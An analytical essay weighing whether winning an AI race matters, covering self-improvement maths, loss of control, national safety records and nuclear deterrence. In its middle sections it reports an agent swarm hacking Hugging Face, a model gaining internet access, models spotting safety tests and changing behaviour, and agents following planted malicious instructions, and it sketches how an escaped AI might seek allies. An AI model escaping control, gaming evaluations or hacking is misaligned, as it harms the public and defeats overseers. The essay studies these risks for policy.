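The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but recursive self-improvement might shorten it. Several economists have modelled this, including Tom Davidson and colleagues, whose 2026 model Ord summarises. The model starts with AI that can do research as well as people. If the software then becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who look for the next improvement. Progress is slowed because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and good ideas get harder to find.

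Chan and colleagues quantify this balance with the ratio r = λ/β, where λ measures the extra progress that comes from extra research effort and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress slows down if r is below 1, stays steady if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

The averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, imply that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, the second takes about three and a half, and the ninth takes half a month. After about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and progress that would have taken a year at the initial pace would take about five weeks.

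On that path, a lead of the same length would become more valuable over time. At the beginning, a country six months ahead would have AI about 2.5 times as capable as its rival's. Seventeen months later, if it were still six months ahead, its AI would be about 50 times as capable. For a two-month lead, the ratio would rise from 1.4 to about 8. This growing gap in capability is why Ord thinks self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

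But the data behind these estimates are weak. The 90% credible intervals for r run from as low as 0.38 to as high as 3.2, so the data are consistent with progress that fades away. Compute was also growing rapidly during the years the data cover, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

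Ord makes a different criticism, that simple equations of this kind mislead by treating improvement as continuous. They can predict that capability will reach infinity on a particular date, but he points out that each AI has to finish its work before its successor can begin. He calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Large training runs can take three months or more, and although AI might shorten them, Ord doubts that it could reduce them to almost nothing.

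He expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, then settle into a faster but steady exponential, and finally level off. Even without growth exploding to infinity, a short lead could still be valuable. If AI research became ten times as fast and stayed there, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

### Would a shortage of chips slow it down?

The main objection to a takeoff driven by software alone is that even a million brilliant AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training runs that did not directly produce a finished product.

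The crux is whether a new training method has to be tested on a model nearly as large as the one it is meant for. If it does, each generation's experiments need more compute than the last. In that case, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, a shortage of compute matters much less. Laboratories already predict the performance of large models from small ones in some cases, but nobody knows how far this can go. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if AI automates both software and hardware research quickly enough, though new chip factories take years to build.

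The value of America's advantage in chips depends partly on how much compute experiments need. If they need a lot, the takeoff will be slower and a given lead will be worth less, but China will find it hard to catch up by copying software. If they need little, the takeoff could be very fast, and a Chinese laboratory with a stolen model and a modest supply of chips might have its own takeoff. Anthropic argues that more compute leads to more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and a durable lead. That is plausible, but the more this argument depends on scarce compute, the weaker the case for a takeoff lasting days or weeks.

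*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds researchers divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. In an earlier survey, cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching a high human level.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

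AI now does a large share of the work in the leading laboratories. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

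The companies reported these figures themselves, and both benefit if people believe their products are transforming research. Some of the people who cite the figures work at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the figures all show increases that are too large to dismiss.

AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Estimates of AI's overall benefit vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about four.

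Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the laboratories added no more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they use a value of 1.
2. How much a more capable AI adds to research effort.
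3. How much better algorithms raise AI's capability. They use a value of about 6.5, based on Epoch AI's index.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that each one-point gain has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. The feedback loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs, though they think it has been getting stronger.

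They also warn that the loop could take hold in some fields and not others. AI learns fastest where it can check its own answers, as in coding and much of mathematics. It might become superhuman at making algorithms more efficient and remain mediocre at running a factory or planning a military campaign. A country could then be years ahead in AI research but gain much less from that lead in other fields.

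If the loop did become self-sustaining, other countries might not notice at first. Chan and colleagues warn that laboratories could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. The gap between released American and Chinese models might still be three months while the gap between their unreleased models was growing much faster.

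## If AI escapes human control, does it matter who built it?

A country that led during a fast takeoff would benefit only if it kept control of its AI. If it lost control, most of the reasons for preferring an American AI to a Chinese one would no longer apply, because neither the US Constitution nor the Chinese Communist Party would constrain an AI that ignored its operators.

Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this view furthest. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast interview, he argues that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes, and that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop it. His book's title combines the claim that anyone who built a superintelligence would lose control of it with the claim that it would then make no difference who had built it. Someone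 who thinks control is difficult but possible could accept the second claim and still care who builds the AI, since one country might be better at preventing an escape.

### Why origin might stop mattering

A government's aims affect what an AI does only if the AI pursues them, and Rendall and colleagues describe two ways developers could fail to make it do so. Developers might set the wrong objective and get an AI that does what they wrote down instead of what they meant. Or they might reward the right behaviour without knowing what goal produces it. For example, if a laboratory rewards a model whenever human testers approve of its work, the model's goal could become doing good work or getting approval, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. The difference would show only once the model could deceive the testers or take over the approval process. American and Chinese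 laboratories train their models in much the same way, so both have this problem.

An AI could harm people without hating them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, and an AI that gathered them might use up things people need. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the manager of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants. If an AI escaped human control, this danger would be the same whichever country had built it.

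In the Astral Codex Ten essay on technology races, Scott Alexander argues that a fast takeoff would almost certainly end with AI escaping human control, because developers would have no time to correct an AI at one level of ability before it reached a far higher one. If he is right, the leader would have its largest lead when it was least able to use it. Alexander doubts that such a takeoff will happen, because AI needs so much compute.

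Nobody knows how likely an escape is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

### Would an escaped AI keep some of its makers' values?

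A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI might escape human control but keep some of the values its makers trained into it. For example, a Chinese system trained to value social stability might still value it after it stopped taking orders from Beijing, and an American system might still prefer to ask people's permission.

Today's models pick up some of their makers' outlook. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. But a model may repeat a government's line on Taiwan only because its training rewarded that answer, without having any goal about Taiwan. If it later escaped and had no more reason to give the answers people wanted, it might drop the line.

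The traces might also be similar. American and Chinese companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and Chinese laboratories have copied behaviour directly from American models through distillation.

Even if national differences survived, it is hard to predict which country's AI would be better. An AI that still pursued order, but no longer for the benefit of the people it was supposed to help, could be worse than an indifferent one. An American AI might still try to hold users' attention but stop telling them the truth.

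Some philosophers are more hopeful. They think a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right values for itself, in which case it would not matter who built it. Rendall and colleagues point out that this assumes intelligent beings converge on the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute, and that an AI might recognise those insights without acting on them.

It is therefore plausible, though not certain, that it no longer matters which country built a superintelligence if it escapes control and has goals that no human wants. This is less plausible for an AI that only partly escapes control.

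### Would a limited loss of control spare the builder?

A less capable AI might escape and do serious damage before people stopped it. The country that built it would have some advantages in dealing with it, because the developer would have records of its training and behaviour, and the government could order local data centres to shut down.

But an escaped AI would start inside its developer's network, so the developer would be the nearest target. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's swarm of agents hacked Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet that size would cross national borders, and it would hit the United States hard because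 so much of the American economy is online.

An escaped AI might look for help from the builder's enemies. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Both this scenario and the hope that an escaped AI would do most of its damage abroad are speculative.

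Where a model's copies are stored may matter more than its developer's nationality. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to shut it down. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Chinese laboratories have released more of their best models with open weights, which makes a Chinese model harder to recall if it turns out to be dangerous.

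### How origin changes the odds

Even if origin is irrelevant after an escape, it can affect the chance of one. If a future in which people lose control has a value of zero, whoever built the AI, the formula for the stake becomes simpler:

pA × VA − pB × VB

Here pA is the chance that people keep control if country A is first, VA is the value of the future if they do, and pB and VB are the same for country B. As an invented example, suppose pA is 80%, VA is 100, pB is 70% and VB is 80. The expected values are then 80 and 56, so the stake is 24 points in A's favour. Of these, 10 come from safety, because A being first adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 100. The other 14 come from values, because A's future is worth 20 points more, multiplied by the 70% chance of control that B also offers.

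Other invented numbers show how much the answer depends on safety:

| Case | Chance of control (A, B) | Value if control holds (A, B) | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80%, 70% | 100, 80 | 24 |
| Equally safe | 70%, 70% | 100, 80 | 14 |
| Equally good values | 80%, 70% | 100, 100 | 10 |
| A is more reckless | 50%, 70% | 100, 80 | −6 |
| Both will probably lose control | 8%, 7% | 100, 80 | 2.4 |

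If A's chance of keeping control fell below 56%, it would be better for B to be first, despite A's better values.

The last case is close to Soares's view. Having A first instead of B adds only 2.4 points, while raising the chance of control by ten percentage points adds 10 if A is first and 8 if B is. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI should therefore care much more about safety than about who wins. Alexander reaches the same conclusion for a different reason: he thinks the future would be similar under the American constitution, China's National People's Congress or Meta's corporate charter, and that the difference is too small to justify reducing humanity's chance of survival.

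The formula assumes that an escaped AI keeps none of its makers' values. If instead some values survived, an escaped American AI might leave a future worth 5 and an escaped Chinese one a future worth 0. With America as country A, the stake would then rise by 1 point in the first case, from 24 to 25, and by 4.6 points in the last, from 2.4 to 7. So whether traces of the makers' values survive matters most to people who expect an escape.

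### What do the safety records measure?

The best evidence on pA and pB would be data on how often each country's AI acts against its operators' wishes and how quickly its developers notice. Most published comparisons measure misuse instead.

The best-known figures come from the same NIST evaluation, where DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, a trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But a model that helps a criminal is obeying its user, so these figures are little evidence of whether it would resist being switched off.

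Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their tasks. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. This finding is closer to loss of control, although the owners lost control to an attacker rather than to the AI.

These tests come from an agency whose job includes advancing American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary used them to declare that American AI "dominates". Dong Ting of Tsinghua University complains, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, that governments invoke safety to protect favoured firms and justify export controls. But the agency has also published results favourable to a Chinese company. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model refused most malicious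 requests about hacking, even when testers used a jailbreak. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It still answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and in ten tests it never refused to build a cyberattack.

Moonshot has tried to limit what its model can do as well as what it will agree to do. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This is mainly a precaution against misuse, but it could also help with control, because a model that is worse at hacking should be less able to break out of its developer's servers. The benefit is limited, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is still a much better hacker than its predecessor, which scored only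 33%.

According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, though some may test more than they publish. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, found serious risks in Chinese models but did not name most of the models. Unpublished testing could still make a model safer, but outsiders have no way to check.

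Companies can also get better at preventing misuse without getting better at preventing loss of control. Concordia AI, a Beijing group that tests models from both countries, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

The clearest failure of control so far happened at an American company. Amodei says the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the incident happened in a private research environment, before the stage at which the model might have undergone a voluntary outside audit.

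On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

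The pauses are evidence both for and against OpenAI. It was willing to interrupt valuable work while competitors carried on, and because Chinese models were two to four months behind, America kept its lead despite a few weeks' delay. But both pauses followed failures, and the second began about a month after OpenAI announced the first.

Similar failures in China might never become public. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR, an independent evaluation group, also investigated it. The lack of a comparable report from a Chinese company could mean that its AI is safer, that its AI is not yet capable of such an attack, or that the company kept an incident quiet.

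American companies have done more than Chinese ones to look for misalignment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praises Anthropic's tests of whether its models can scheme or do AI research by themselves. Chinese testing has been less consistent. CAICT's safety benchmark covered the desire for power in 2024, but an update in May 2025 reported only hallucination (AI making things up), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT added deception and loss of control in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

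Even good tests may be misleading if a model knows it is being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 60% on a measure of whether models can recognise a safety evaluation. Researchers at Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models changed their behaviour when they recognised a safety evaluation. Rendall and colleagues say that frontier models in general, not just Chinese ones, can often tell when they are being tested, and they cite OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra.

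Safeguards also vary widely among companies in the same country. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of America's advantage over China in safeguards. So if xAI or Meta built advanced AI first, the fact that the company was American would be much weaker evidence that it was careful. The Future of Life Institute finds that the safety frameworks of all five leading American developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

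On this evidence, the most careful American companies probably have a better chance of controlling a given system than their Chinese rivals, because they test more for misalignment and publish more of what they find. But the misuse figures overstate the difference. American companies also build the most capable systems, which may be the hardest to control.

### Which government would stop sooner?

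If an AI started to escape human control, someone would have to notice and be willing to stop it. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the Chinese government is preparing to do both. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*), he said the Communist Party fears that someone will use AI to take away its power. He cited a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of cybersecurity, who said that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are.

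Shih expects the Party to put people in every government agency and company that uses AI, to stop the AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has someone who can shut it down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a person.

If Shih is right, the Party's obsession with power could protect everyone else, because the Party is unusually alert to rivals and a rogue superintelligence would be one. Switching off a dangerous AI would work just as well if the Party did it only to keep its power. The American government has less opportunity to act. It does not run the laboratories, and no check it required would have caught the Hugging Face incident in advance.

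However, the Party may be watching for the wrong signs. When Patel asked what would make officials shut down an AI, Shih's first example was an AI spreading material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. A misaligned AI that praised the Party and wrote excellent code would not raise that concern. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese officials may not mean the same thing by "AI safety" as Western researchers. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means "security", which can include the security of the Party.

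Chinese official bodies have sent mixed signals about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. National guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. But official interest seems to be growing. A standards body's 90-page report on AI agents recommended ways for people to intervene in a running system, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and in September China's AI regulator warned about loss of control.

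A government also has to hear about a problem before it can act, and officials in authoritarian systems have strong reasons to hide bad news. Shih says Xi purges officials who are slow to carry out his policies, and that most members of the committees he chairs rank too far below him to argue. An engineer who reported a dangerous model might embarrass the company, the local government that had invested in it and the official who was supposed to oversee it. Any of them could decide not to report the problem.

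China's response to COVID-19 shows both tendencies. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in early January 2020 for warning his colleagues about the new disease. Less than three weeks later, the government locked down the city of about 11 million people, which few democracies could have done so quickly. Acting forcefully after weeks of delay might be enough against a virus, but a superintelligence could use those weeks to copy itself to other countries.

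Shih says that specialists have many ways to reach senior officials, and that Xi asks them unscripted questions. One specialist, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and later warned publicly that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. China's leaders may therefore understand the general danger, but it would be harder for them to learn that a particular company's model had just become dangerous.

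Even if they did learn this, the Party's desire for power would not always favour caution. Shih says the Party will accept worse public health to avoid making scientists more independent, and a safe pause might require independent scientists with the authority to stop a project. He also says Xi wants to win the technological competition with the United States. Xi might still value an AI that seemed to strengthen China long after its engineers had become afraid of it.

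American employees can warn the public as well as their bosses, and journalists can keep reporting a story that a company would prefer to suppress. People outside the company are therefore more likely to find out, but that does not give them the power to stop the AI. OpenAI's pauses were its own decisions. An American president who believed that "whoever wins AI wins" might not order a pause that the company did not want.

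Shih's argument makes it more plausible that China's leaders would stop a rogue AI once they recognised it, but it does not show that they would recognise it sooner. A delay in recognising it would be especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. If AI capability doubled twice a month and a warning took a month to get from an engineer to the Politburo, the AI would be four times as capable by the time the warning arrived. An American engineer might reach the chief executive the same day, but the chief executive could still carry on because a competitor was close behind.

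## Could the first country turn its lead into lasting dominance?

A country that built the first superintelligence and kept control of it would not automatically dominate the world. To create an aligned singleton, it would have to do four things:

1. Use its AI to speed up research until it was far ahead of every rival.
2. Turn that research into new weapons or overwhelming economic weight.
3. Take away its rivals' ability to retaliate, especially with nuclear weapons.
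4. Stop everyone else from building a superintelligence later.

The first three steps would give the country a decisive strategic advantage, and the fourth would make that advantage last. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be 24%. The 70% is invented, and people who expect a very fast takeoff would choose a higher number.

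### Getting far enough ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. They picture AI progress as a series of levels, where a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who want to race seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate even those just one level below.

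Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also thinks the size of the lead matters more than the date superintelligence is built, so America would not become dominant by building it a week before China. However, if automated research widened the lead, the leading country could use its AI to interfere with rival programmes.

The leader would also have to prevent theft of its AI models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. In 2025 most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes were unlikely to get them to level four. Rivals might also sabotage the leader's data centres before its lead became too wide.

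An intelligence explosion could happen too fast for theft or sabotage to erase the leader's advantage, but it would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, and their payoff table reflects that doubt. People who favour racing would give a country 4 points for racing alone and 3 points if neither country raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give 3 points for either outcome, so a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

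### Turning research into power

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that they do not explain precisely how the country would come to dominate. The Spanish also had advantages besides better weapons, since Hernán Cortés had thousands of local allies and smallpox killed many of his enemies.

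The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of RAND's collection, points out that a country with a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still have to build the factories and train its armed forces. That would involve thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Better robots could shorten the delay, but building them would also take time.

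The leader might instead become so rich that nobody could resist it. If two economies started equal and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 5%, the first would be more than eight times as large after ten years. In the past, such a country could have bought a much larger army and conquered its rival. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have changed this. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has been unable to invade it safely or make it give up its bombs.

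He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its own survival were at stake.

This protects a nuclear power from conquest, but not from decline. Delaney counts China as almost totally disempowered if it is no longer a great power, even if the Communist Party still governs it. American economic growth might cause that without a war. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a dominant power could coerce them more easily unless a nuclear ally protected them.

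### Could AI find every submarine and launcher?

A nuclear power deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, an ability known as a secure second strike. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons before launch, block the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles.

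Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which may detect a submarine's surface wake. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) suggests adding satellites that use lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them.

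The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is a partial precedent for an attacker gaining an advantage over a defender. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the Navy was good at tracking these submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet nuclear deterrent at once.

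Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI is better suited to finding these trucks. American satellites probably collect more images than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives an AI pictures to learn from. AI would narrow down where the trucks could be, so an attacker would have less area to bomb. Lalwani and Winter-Levy reply that the two countries could cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

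An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of these weapons at the same time. Suppose that a rival had 100 launchers and 10 submarines, and that the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 110 would be only 33%. At 99.9% each, it would be 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

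These numbers are invented, and a real attacker would not know the true ones. Fearon argues that nobody could reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to be 100% certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Disarming China might not be enough either. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines success as incapacitating every other state's arsenal, including Russia's.

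### Could it block the order to fire?

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command networks, though he is very uncertain. A cyberattack would need no new satellites or missiles, so it could come sooner than the other threats. But governments guard these networks closely, and an attacker could not rehearse on the real ones without risking a war. Fearon recommends disconnecting the command networks more rigorously from outside networks.

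Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system nicknamed Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. A cyberattack might therefore only delay retaliation, though the delay could help an attacker who was also hunting for submarines and launchers.

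### Could it shoot down the missiles?

An attacker with good enough missile defence would not have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons, because it could intercept the few it missed. But a missile flying between America and Russia or China travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in about half an hour. It can also release decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

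Pimpale makes the strongest case that AI could change this, arguing that disarming a nuclear power is possible in principle but has been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender could buy ten for the price of one missile. A country with much better AI could then build tens of thousands of space-based interceptors, along with the satellites to find submarines and launchers, while its rival still paid the old prices.

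But that example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. Even a tenfold reduction is ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and production.

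Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

### Would countermeasures come in time?

Fearon's case depends on rivals having time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would only delay the leader's dominance, because a country without comparable AI could not improve its defences quickly enough. This objection is serious, especially if the leader's factories also became much faster. But at today's speeds the attacker would need years too. An AI might design a network of ten thousand satellites in a week, but its owner would still have to build and launch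 them. Other countries would notice and could respond with netting and decoys, which take much less time.

Perhaps a superintelligence would find a way to disarm a nuclear power that nobody has thought of. Fearon complains that useful discussion of policy is impossible if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, so he looks for things it could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's private coin tosses, so the general could use them to decide where to send nuclear launchers. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

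The comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it does not show that deterrence would fail. Against AGI, or in the first few years of a superintelligence, Fearon's case seems stronger than Pimpale's. An attempt to overcome deterrence could be dangerous even if it failed. Horowitz (2026) finds that states less confident in their second strike seem more likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a war at machine speed.

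### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not last

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence to the first atomic bombs, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

Secrecy could not have preserved the monopoly for long. Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb would work, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American design. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. American intelligence also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In September 1949, a few weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

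Diplomacy failed too. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority but wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give them up first.

The remaining option was force, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Gwern writes in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that this could at least in theory have preserved American supremacy, but that the United States was never going to do it. The United States had few bombs in the first years after the war, the Soviet army was close to Western Europe, and an unprovoked attack would have killed huge numbers of people.

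A monopoly on superintelligence might be easier to enforce than one on atomic bombs, because a superintelligence might find secret laboratories and disable their computers without killing anyone. But a superintelligence would also be easier to copy, since a thief who stole its weights would have the AI itself rather than instructions for building one.

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Wang thinks America might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage was decisive immediately. Roggeveen replies that being first clearly mattered during the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb. He thinks it is less clear that coming second, or even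 fourth, mattered much in the Cold War.

### What happens after the winner wins?

Gwern asks people who want to race what they would do if America built AGI a year or two before China, and China's leaders then realised their mistake and started their own crash programme. America could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern doubts that these people have chosen any of the options, or that a government would carry out their choice. Asking the AGI for a plan would not help if it proposed something the government had already refused to do.

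People who want a lead only to buy time for safety work can answer that they never meant to stay ahead forever. But the challenge is serious for anyone who wants to race because they think a Chinese superintelligence would be intolerable, since it would presumably still be intolerable if it arrived a year later.

Steven Adler, who used to work on preparing for AGI at OpenAI, argues that winning would mean containing China, which is much harder than beating it. America would have to keep China from ever reaching certain capabilities. A Chinese AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally would be a threat, no matter how much better America's AI was. America would also need to verify that China had stopped trying. Otherwise China might secretly overtake it, or lose control of its own AI in the rush to catch up.

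Adler says that researchers have barely studied how to verify that a country is not building advanced AI. China would have the same interest in containing America, he adds, and reliable verification could help both countries avoid the race in the first place, since a country that could check on its rival would have less need to win.

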